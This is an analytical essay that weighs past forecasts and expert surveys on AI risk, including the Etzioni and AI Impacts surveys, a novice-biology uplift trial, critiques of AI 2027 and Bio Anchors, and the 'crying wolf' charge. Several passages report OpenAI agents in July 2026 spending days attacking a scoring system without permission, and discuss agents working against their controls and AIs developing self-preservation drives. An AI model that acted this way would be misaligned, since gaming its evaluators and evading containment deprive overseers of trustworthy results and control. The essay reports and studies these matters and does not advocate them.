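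| Sutskever | Developer | Late 2024: pre-training has plateaued and will end | Superintelligence will come and be less predictable | Largely right about the change of method | November 2025: the main problem is how powerful AI will be |
| Pichai | Developer | December 2024: progress will get harder | None drawn | Progress sped up; right about better reasoning | June 2025: the risk is "pretty high", but people will probably rally |
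| Sacks | Official and investor | August 2025: no rapid take-off; AGI is overhyped | The doom narratives "were wrong" | Competition continued; progress sped up | September 2026: the risks "can be managed" |
| Marcus | Outside critic | November 2025: scaling is "largely played out" | Models bring misinformation, insecure software and other harms | Wrong about AI as a whole; unsettled for pre-training | September 2026: "I doubt the world is ready" |

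Marcus is an outside critic, and his mistakes weaken his case against people who warned of imminent AGI. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that the technology was vital. That argument depends on the warnings having been greatly exaggerated. Marcus supported it with a list from summer 2025 of things that language models couldn't do, and wrote that he was "hard-pressed" to find any domain in which they truly acted autonomously. A year later, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking a scoring system without anyone's permission.

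In the same list, Marcus wrote that the conversation about AGI risk "only becomes relevant" if models can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and that he saw no evidence of this beyond menial work such as completing lines of code. That could easily have served as a reassurance, but by the same test, the mathematical results of 2026 should have made him more worried. His worry does seem to have grown a little, since he wrote after Astra's release that he felt less confident about what the system could do and what new risks it might bring.

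But his support for precautions never depended on the forecast. He wrote that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot" of time to prepare. Someone who accepted all his technical claims in 2022 would have been wrong about the speed of progress but would still have favoured more work on safety.

Sacks's position has changed more than the table shows. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan article that praises him, reports that in May 2025 he called the loss of control over a superintelligence a legitimate worry, while complaining of hype for which there was "simply no evidence". His post that August was therefore more dismissive than his comments in May.

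By September 2026 he had left his post as AI adviser, though he still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that public fear was "becoming a panic", but he no longer argued that events had refuted the fear. He said that companies must make their products safe, that anyone who couldn't should step aside, and that a pause would let China race ahead. He didn't explain how a company could find out whether it can control what it is building, which it would need to know to follow his advice.

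In November he went further in treating the technology as real. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him predicting a state that would use AI for censorship and be "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here". In August 2025 he had called AGI overhyped and named an alliance of corporate and state power as the most likely bad outcome. He seems to have sharply raised his estimate of the technology while keeping the same main fear.

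On 1 December 2026 a social media account shared another quotation from Sacks, in which he worried about a company training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. This is a warning about loss of control, though he aimed it at Anthropic's choices and not at AI development in general. His reassurance had therefore changed. He still opposed a pause, but gave different reasons.

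Other people in the industry stopped describing the danger as distant. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. LeCun had been Meta's chief AI scientist until a year earlier.

### Forecasts that failed in the other direction

Developers have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote in Nautilus six years later that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton now warns that AI may wipe out humanity, so his mistake, like Marcus's mistakes, is a reason to treat the dates he predicts with caution.

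Marcus has collected other examples. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. A Google leader promised that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2017. Altman said in August 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD student could, a claim Marcus called absurd.

But Marcus also mocked Altman in 2022 for claiming that computers would soon think, read legal documents and give medical advice. People now use chatbots for the last two every day, although the advice is not always good. Counting only the failed predictions on such a list makes the forecaster look less accurate than they were.

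Marcus blames both companies and doomers for the hype, because an exaggerated forecast may raise money and also frighten people. If the forecast fails, listeners may dismiss warnings that were based on other evidence.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had expected larger and more capable models to be aligned without much special effort. He gave up this reassuring forecast late in 2026. Shapira, in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, quotes him as saying that he no longer believes alignment "will just fall out". Microsoft builds and sells AI, so he had a strong commercial reason to keep his earlier view.

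## Machine-learning researchers judging risks outside their field

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He was a leading expert on how neural networks recognise images, but his forecast also depended on what radiologists do, how hospitals adopt new equipment and who is held responsible for a missed tumour, and he had no special knowledge of those subjects. Most claims about AI risk, whether warnings or reassurances, also depend on both machine learning and other subjects.

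Take the claim that AI will help somebody kill a great many people with an engineered virus. In simplified form,

P(mass death) = P(somebody tries) × P(a model gives correct help) × P(the laboratory work succeeds) × P(the virus spreads and kills)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who trains models for a living is well placed to estimate the second. The others call for people who study terrorism, laboratory biology and epidemics. If she knows the second probability exactly but can say only that the third lies between 1% and 50%, her total is still uncertain by a factor of 50.

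A machine-learning researcher's skill is most useful on questions about model behaviour, such as what a change in the reward will teach an agent to do. It might have helped her foresee that OpenAI's agents would attack the scoring software in July 2026, but a security engineer was better placed to judge whether the sandbox would contain them. Whether a company will delay a product while a rival catches up is a question about business and politics. Forecasting AI progress seems closer to her expertise, and researchers have surveyed people in her field about it for years.

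### A survey that did not ask about danger

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the AAAI, a professional association, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. The AAAI sent out the survey's only question, which used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

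That September Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, under a subtitle claiming that few of "the people who should really know" thought AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about any threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried.

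Etzioni's premise was sound, since most of the fellows who replied did think superintelligence was distant. His mistake was to assume that a danger more than 25 years away is no danger. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same reasoning would dismiss climate change. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. This evidence needs some care too, because the figure combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe" and so doesn't show how many respondents expected a catastrophe.

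Etzioni's published response dealt mostly with tone. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had offered. He did not address the objection that the data concerned timing rather than risk.

### What the larger surveys measure

Etzioni's 25 years end in 2041. AI researchers have since come to expect very capable machines at about that time, according to four surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents named the year by which they saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047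 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

This median moved 19 years closer in eight years. A good forecaster shouldn't expect her estimate to keep moving in one direction, because she would already have allowed for any change she could foresee. The largest jump came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT surprised almost everyone and AI Impacts began inviting authors from more conferences. Still, the drift suggests researchers were underestimating progress in their own field.

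The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the median was 2098, 56 years later than the median for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain it. Quoting only one of the two dates can make the same researchers sound alarmed or relaxed.

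The mean answer for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 18%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. People who quote this as the chance of extinction leave out the loss of power. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticised how the previous round framed this question. The survey's leader, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, attributes some of the doubts about the survey to misunderstandings of its method.

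Low response is a harder problem. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it could use 1,580. About half of those who answered the question on extinction and loss of power gave a probability of at least 10%. Suppose that only 20% of the people who never replied would have said the same. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 23%

The 20% figure is invented, and the majority who didn't reply could just as easily be more worried than those who did. The same doubt applies to the survey's more reassuring results, such as the 34% who wanted AI to develop faster (another 34% wanted it slower).

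Even those who replied may have thought less carefully about their probabilities than it appears. When AI Impacts asked about particular scenarios, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. The two studies questioned different people, so their results don't contradict each other, but someone who really saw a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment might be expected to mention it first.

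Staff at the frontier laboratories are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample, because the laboratories now publish less at the conferences from which it drew names. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has filmed interviews with 12 of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade admits that the 12 are not representative, since it approached people it knew and many of them work on safety. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her too, because a laboratory pays her.

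*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a slower procedure called a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 of them rated 24 risks. If business went on as usual, they thought, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Taken at face value this is extraordinary. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

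1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks overlap, which lowers the total. The study's examples of a catastrophe also included not only more than a million deaths but a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The risks rated among the most severe ranged from weapons and cyberattacks to false information and the centralisation of power, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of them.

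### Experts' forecasts of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions that can be checked within a few years. In spring 2026 it asked experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events in general) and members of the public about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the horizon on 20 April as 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

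Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months. METR's better-known 50% horizon had doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and faster after that, so the experts were in effect predicting a slowdown. Nobody can score these forecasts before the year ends. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so some forecasters had newer evidence than others.

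The experts differed more from the superforecasters over the longer term. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. Specialist knowledge evidently doesn't lead people to the most dramatic forecast. The experts also expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories did, as Portfolio notes.

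The institute corrected a technical mistake of its own after critics objected. It had reported a 23% probability that progress by 2030 would match its "rapid" scenario, but it had asked experts what share of the panel would later say it had. The institute changed the wording, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

### Familiarity with safety research

Surveys of this kind show that researchers disagree, but not why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the reasons by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he invited.

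The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people had overstated the catastrophic risks, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Those in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But at least about a fifth of all respondents must have agreed with a statement from each cluster, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

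The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with terms from safety research, such as "instrumental convergence". This is the tendency of systems with different goals to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Russell's coffee-fetching machine is an example. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term. In his detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably more, because the 63% includes people who had only heard of it.

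Knowledge and worry were linked, but only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The contrast looks sharper for "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term, 15% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. However, that 15% must be only three or four people, because so few respondents knew the term.

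Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Their published average scores all match multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages come from seven people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. He may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and joining a safety fellowship could make people both more worried and more familiar with the terminology, so a correlation can't establish which came first. Field also had each respondent read a short passage, which for most of them was a warning by Russell or another writer, and their opinions hardly changed. This is slight evidence against his explanation, although five minutes' reading is a weak test of whether learning the research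 would change people's views.

Knowing a field's vocabulary is a poor measure of whether someone judges the field correctly. Astronomers know fewer astrological terms than astrologers do, but they judge astrology more accurately. Half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most didn't know the technical name for the idea. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about empirical machine learning than the others did. A developer who dismissed them for that would have no better reason than a safety researcher who dismissed the unconcerned for not knowing safety terms.

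### Habits of the profession

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation that has less to do with what researchers have read and more to do with their experience. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they describe a "central dogma" of deep learning, that a new kind of problem needs only more training examples. This belief is encouraged by the field's history, because for decades other scientists said that neural networks couldn't do certain things and were often wrong. A technologist who hears a criminologist say that nobody can predict crime may therefore take it for another uninformed doubt. Many technologists also learned their trade on advertising and product recommendations, where failures do little harm, and got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a test. They tended to treat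 doctors and social workers as data labelers rather than experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct this criticism mainly at claims that AI will soon replace whole professions or that AGI is imminent. Hinton's remark about radiologists is a clear example. The criticism also applies to inferring from a model's high score on a biology test that any novice with a chatbot can make a weapon, because this too ignores the difference between test and real-world performance.

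The explanation applies equally to reassuring claims. LeCun's confidence that engineers will correct AI's faults is easy to hold in a field whose failures have mostly done little harm. Even the safety of jet engines, his own example, depended on accident investigators, regulators and pilots, whose expertise is not in building engines.

People who have a reason to be overconfident may still be right, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in AI as Normal Technology that the field has a history of refuting its sceptics. They also applied their own standard unevenly. They called the attempt to align a "supposedly imminent" AGI a fanciful goal, and told readers that they wouldn't waste time arguing with the claims behind it. The essay was short and they had a book to write, but they were acting like reviewers who had already decided which conclusions deserved checking. They were more careful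 on a different point, where they added a note admitting that one paragraph had oversimplified and misrepresented their view.

### Testing a claim about biology

By 2025, language models had outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, and many researchers and officials feared that the models could teach novices to make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory whether the models helped novices with biology work.

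The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The assessors did not know who had used a model. The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks.

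Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on the trial's main question. But with so few successes, the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, increased it more than two and a half times, or had any effect in between. Even if they had doubled it, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

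However, people with models did better at four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that models raised success at a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether models helped. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

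For the models of mid-2025, this result is partly reassuring. Written test scores were not enough evidence to claim that those models would let novices carry out such work. The models had no safety filters, so filters can't explain the result, which makes it more reassuring. But it covers only beginners doing the laboratory step. A trained virologist might gain more from a model, or might gain less because she needs less help. A developer also can't apply the result to a newer model without repeating the work, which takes a laboratory, biologists and a few months. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old.

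## When the critics' technical claims fail

One warning relied on written biology tests, which turned out to be weak evidence for it. Outside critics have also made outright mistakes, such as the energy estimate that Google corrected and Marcus's suggestion in 2022 that scaling might be near its limits. Three further disputes concern warnings about superhuman AI. Critics found errors in the model behind one forecast, evidence from language models seemed to refute an old argument about human values, and the date in another forecast now looks too late.

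### AI 2027's timeline model

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own research. Whether the resulting superintelligence kills everyone depends on what governments do. An appendix modelled when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. With co-author Eli Lifland's preferred settings, the simpler version of the model gave about a 55% chance of this by the end of 2027.

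*AI 2027* came with hedges from the start. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote "We are highly uncertain, of course" when they announced the scenario. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

That June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), after going through the code. The simpler version extended the trend in METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. It started from 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

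t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which never reaches 45 months, however large n is. The starting point therefore hardly matters. The table gives the time needed to reach Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, a horizon of ten working years of 2,000 hours each, before the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
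| One nanosecond | 252 months | 45 months |

An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would be just eight months behind on the second curve. The forecast thus depended heavily on the choice of curve, and the forecasters had given few reasons for choosing it. One of those reasons, that companies now release models sooner after training them, actually counted against the choice, because faster releases would make recent progress look faster than it really was. The forecasters agreed to remove that argument.

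titotal found other faults. The formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the effect at 3% to 30%. Alexander had shared a chart as "AI 2027's prediction", but it did not come from the model. The more complicated version was supposed to build on scores from RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, yet its code ignored the curve that the authors had fitted to those scores and used dates they had chosen by judgment. titotal at first called the write-up of this a falsehood, then found the dates in one of its tables and apologised for the word.

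METR's data had only 11 points, so many curves could fit them. titotal drew six, each with a plausible argument for it, and their dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. titotal endorsed none of the six, and the range undercuts the AI 2027 forecast without showing that such a system is far away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data and didn't need the word "bad" in its title.

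The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first replied that the critique did not significantly move their overall median, then edited the reply to say that it might. In December 2025 they conceded "a few outright errors" in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Fixing everything titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, along with a few smaller problems, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The one bug titotal had directly identified accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

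The forecast moved a long way when its premises failed. The authors still conclude that people should prepare for powerful AI to arrive soon, which is reasonable if the chance is near 30%. Lifland had also allowed in advance for flaws in the argument, as Ord and colleagues recommend. In April 2025 his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, partly because he thought the model might be muddled or incomplete.

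The authors, however, became more confident in the disputed curve. They had originally given faster-than-exponential growth a 45% probability, and in December they said it should have been higher. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must speed up at some point to get there. They had mentioned this argument in the original write-up but doubted how much it proved. It may be a good argument, but it's a new defence of an old assumption, and critics object when people keep a reassurance after its first justification has failed. In the discussion under the critique, Lifland hesitated to add a prominent note saying how much the forecast depended on judgment, because some readers might then think it useless, but he acknowledged that this "might be motivated reasoning".

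In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 forecasters had pushed back their predicted date for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the Guardian and others had implied that the group was once confident about 2027. It also objected that some had compared the group's old most likely year with its new median. This exaggerates the change, because a forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The group admitted that it had not displayed the old medians prominently, and the year in the title of AI 2027 probably added to the confusion.

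AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own forecast, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. METR's horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty chart. Anyone who judged the forecast by the chart would therefore have thought it much too fast.

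In the story, the leading company was also three to nine months ahead, but the authors put the real lead at no more than two months. Sacks had pointed to the same clustering in August 2025, and he was right about that part of the scenario.

In August 2026 the group raised its grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The two grades aren't fully comparable, because the group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which it had done badly. It admitted being wrong about China, which had shown no sign of merging its AI projects, and about American companies' security, which was weaker than the story had predicted. It also wrote that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters, although it had mostly avoided looking at the results first.

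Other forecasters also overestimated AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive predictions about benchmarks. But forecasters in the survey that the AI Futures Project cites underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

The end of 2026 will be a harder test, because a typical run of the original model predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the horizon as 1.5 hours on 20 April. It would have to double about every 40 days to reach 120 hours by 31 December. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so it may be impossible to say for certain whether the prediction came true.

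### Whether AI would misunderstand human values

An older warning was that people would be unable to tell a powerful machine what they want. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. A man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and an explosion throws her out of it. The wish left out nearly everything he cared about, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody could write all of it down. He and others concluded that a powerful AI would probably pursue a goal with something important missing, and the result could be catastrophic.

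In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* that language models had undermined this reasoning. He argued that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in everyday situations about as well as most people, and could readily identify what was wrong with the explosion. Developers now had, in effect, the specification of human values that had seemed impossible to write. Barnett claimed only that this part of alignment had turned out to be easier than expected, not that alignment was solved.

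Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they worried about what a highly intelligent machine would pursue, and had never expected it to misunderstand people. Bensinger had already made this argument in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise describes an AI that may realise its programmers meant something else but follows its literal goal anyway. Chatbots' understanding of human values therefore does not refute the warning.

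But Barnett had explicitly set that claim aside. His question was whether people could specify their values, not whether a machine would understand them or act on them. A developer can now show a plan to a language model, ask whether people would approve, and use the answer to score another AI. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the score still has to shape what the other AI pursues, and that a powerful system will search for plans the scorer wrongly approves. Suppose one plan in every million is terrible but gets top marks from the scorer. A system that considers ten plans will almost never find one, but a system that considers ten million will find about ten.

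How much Barnett's point should lower the estimate of risk depends on the other difficulty. Let s be the chance that people fail to specify what they want, and m the chance that a system pursues something else even if they succeed. Then

P(wrong goal) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − m)

Suppose language models reduce s from 50% to 10%. If m is 20%, the chance of a wrong goal falls from 60% to 28%. If m is 80%, it falls only from 90% to 82%. Yudkowsky thinks m is very high, so he can consistently accept much of what Barnett says and remain almost as worried, though his estimate should still fall a little. The wish-granting device is an example of a bad specification, so readers were not careless to think specification was a large part of the problem.

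Andreessen used the same observation less cautiously a few months before Barnett's essay. In his reply to the paperclip thought experiment, he cited chatbots' skill at moral discussion. That skill is evidence about whether a machine can understand human values, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about what goals the machine would pursue.

### The biological-anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might match human abilities. Her report, known as Biological Anchors, compared the computation needed to train such a system with natural quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain or by every animal brain in evolutionary history. It then considered when developers could afford that much computation. The forecast centred on the 2050s, which supported a warning but could also reassure people who thought 30 years was plenty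 of time.

The forecast depends on the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses a review by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions with later measurements by Epoch. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of chips, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 3. Because of this and some smaller errors, she predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

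Suppose that in 2020 developers were a factor of a trillion short of what they needed. At a constant yearly growth factor g, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

The wait is about 22 years if g is 3.6 and less than 12 if g is 10.7. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms raises g to about 8.3 and cuts the wait to 13 years, so that assumption accounts for most of the difference. The full models are more complicated and give different dates. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of Cotra's model, the result was 2030.

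Cotra took her assumption mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. That is a 1.7-fold improvement each year, and she assumed a lower rate because she expected progress on more general AI to be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the task in that study was an easy one. Cotra had written in her report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noted the same weakness while making a different objection.

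In 2022, Cotra brought her median estimate forward to 2040. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. The commenter wondered whether social pressure had kept her first estimate respectably late, and whether she would have adjusted some other number if she had got the rate of algorithmic progress right. Alexander replied that she had only one relevant study to work from, so she had little room to choose a convenient figure. The commenter answered that her later changes showed how many other parameters she could have adjusted. Neither could settle the question, because an honest mistake and a mild bias towards respectable dates would have produced the same report.

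The estimate of algorithmic progress may also not have been the main error. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can check that until such a system exists. Alexander judges the corrected forecast partly by whether it agrees with what other people now expect, which is a weak test. He also has an interest in the method, because AI 2027's model borrowed from the updated version. Epoch's measurements of algorithmic progress are stronger evidence.

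The people who warn about AI had overestimated the time available, so developers could hardly use the error to reassure anyone. Correcting it brought the forecast date about 20 years closer. Some critics of the forecast dismissed it because any such model might be wrong. Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the assumption that if a forecast is unreliable, things will probably be fine.

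### The charge of crying wolf

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the technology columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. On the same panel, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". Her comparison overstates those earlier fears. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers reasonably feared overhead wires after several fatal accidents, but neither group expected humanity to die out.

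Marcus makes the charge as someone who wants more work on AI safety. He fears that exaggerated forecasts will leave the public unwilling to listen when real AGI arrives. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception" because they treat politics as predictable. AI 2027's record doesn't support such a broad claim, since measurable progress ran at well over half the predicted speed. But the scenario did badly at predicting what the Chinese government would do, which supports Mock's point about politics.

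Dated predictions of catastrophe that have clearly failed are hard to find. People who say that critics' predictions have failed often cite proposals for regulation instead. In 2023, for example, a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, arguing that they could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already given away a model above that threshold, and no catastrophe followed. The threshold now looks far too low, but people can ask for precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely. Others cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, which can't be called a failure before 2043.

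The usual reply is that an uneventful early stage doesn't refute a warning about a later one. If the resident below the dam says that it will fail when the water reaches 40 metres, ten quiet years at 20 metres don't prove her wrong. This reply is sound as long as she named the level beforehand. If the dam holds at 40 metres and she says that she meant 50, and then says 60 when it holds at 50, no level the dam withstands can count against her.

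What an uneventful stage shows depends on what the warning said about that stage. Suppose a reader gives a warning even odds of being right, and it implies a 20% chance of visible trouble with each new generation of models, whereas no trouble is expected if it is wrong. After five quiet generations her confidence should fall to

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 1) ≈ 25%

If, according to the warning, nothing will happen before the sixth generation, her confidence stays at 50%. But someone who protects a warning this way can't also count early incidents as confirmation. The July 2026 break-in supports the fear that agents will work against their controls, but only if years without such incidents would have counted against that fear.

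Yudkowsky's position is harder to test than most because he argues that an AI might improve itself into a superintelligence with little notice, and he has generally refused to say when. His refusal may honestly reflect what he knows, and it does not make him wrong. But outsiders can learn little about whether he is right from years in which this does not happen, so they have to judge his position by his other arguments and by evidence about how AI systems behave.

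Successful precautions can also make a warning look mistaken. Computers largely kept working on 1 January 2000, partly because programmers had spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Anyone who doubted the danger could have tested it by setting the clock forward on an uncorrected program. A warning about AI needs a similar test, such as checking what a model does with its safeguards removed.

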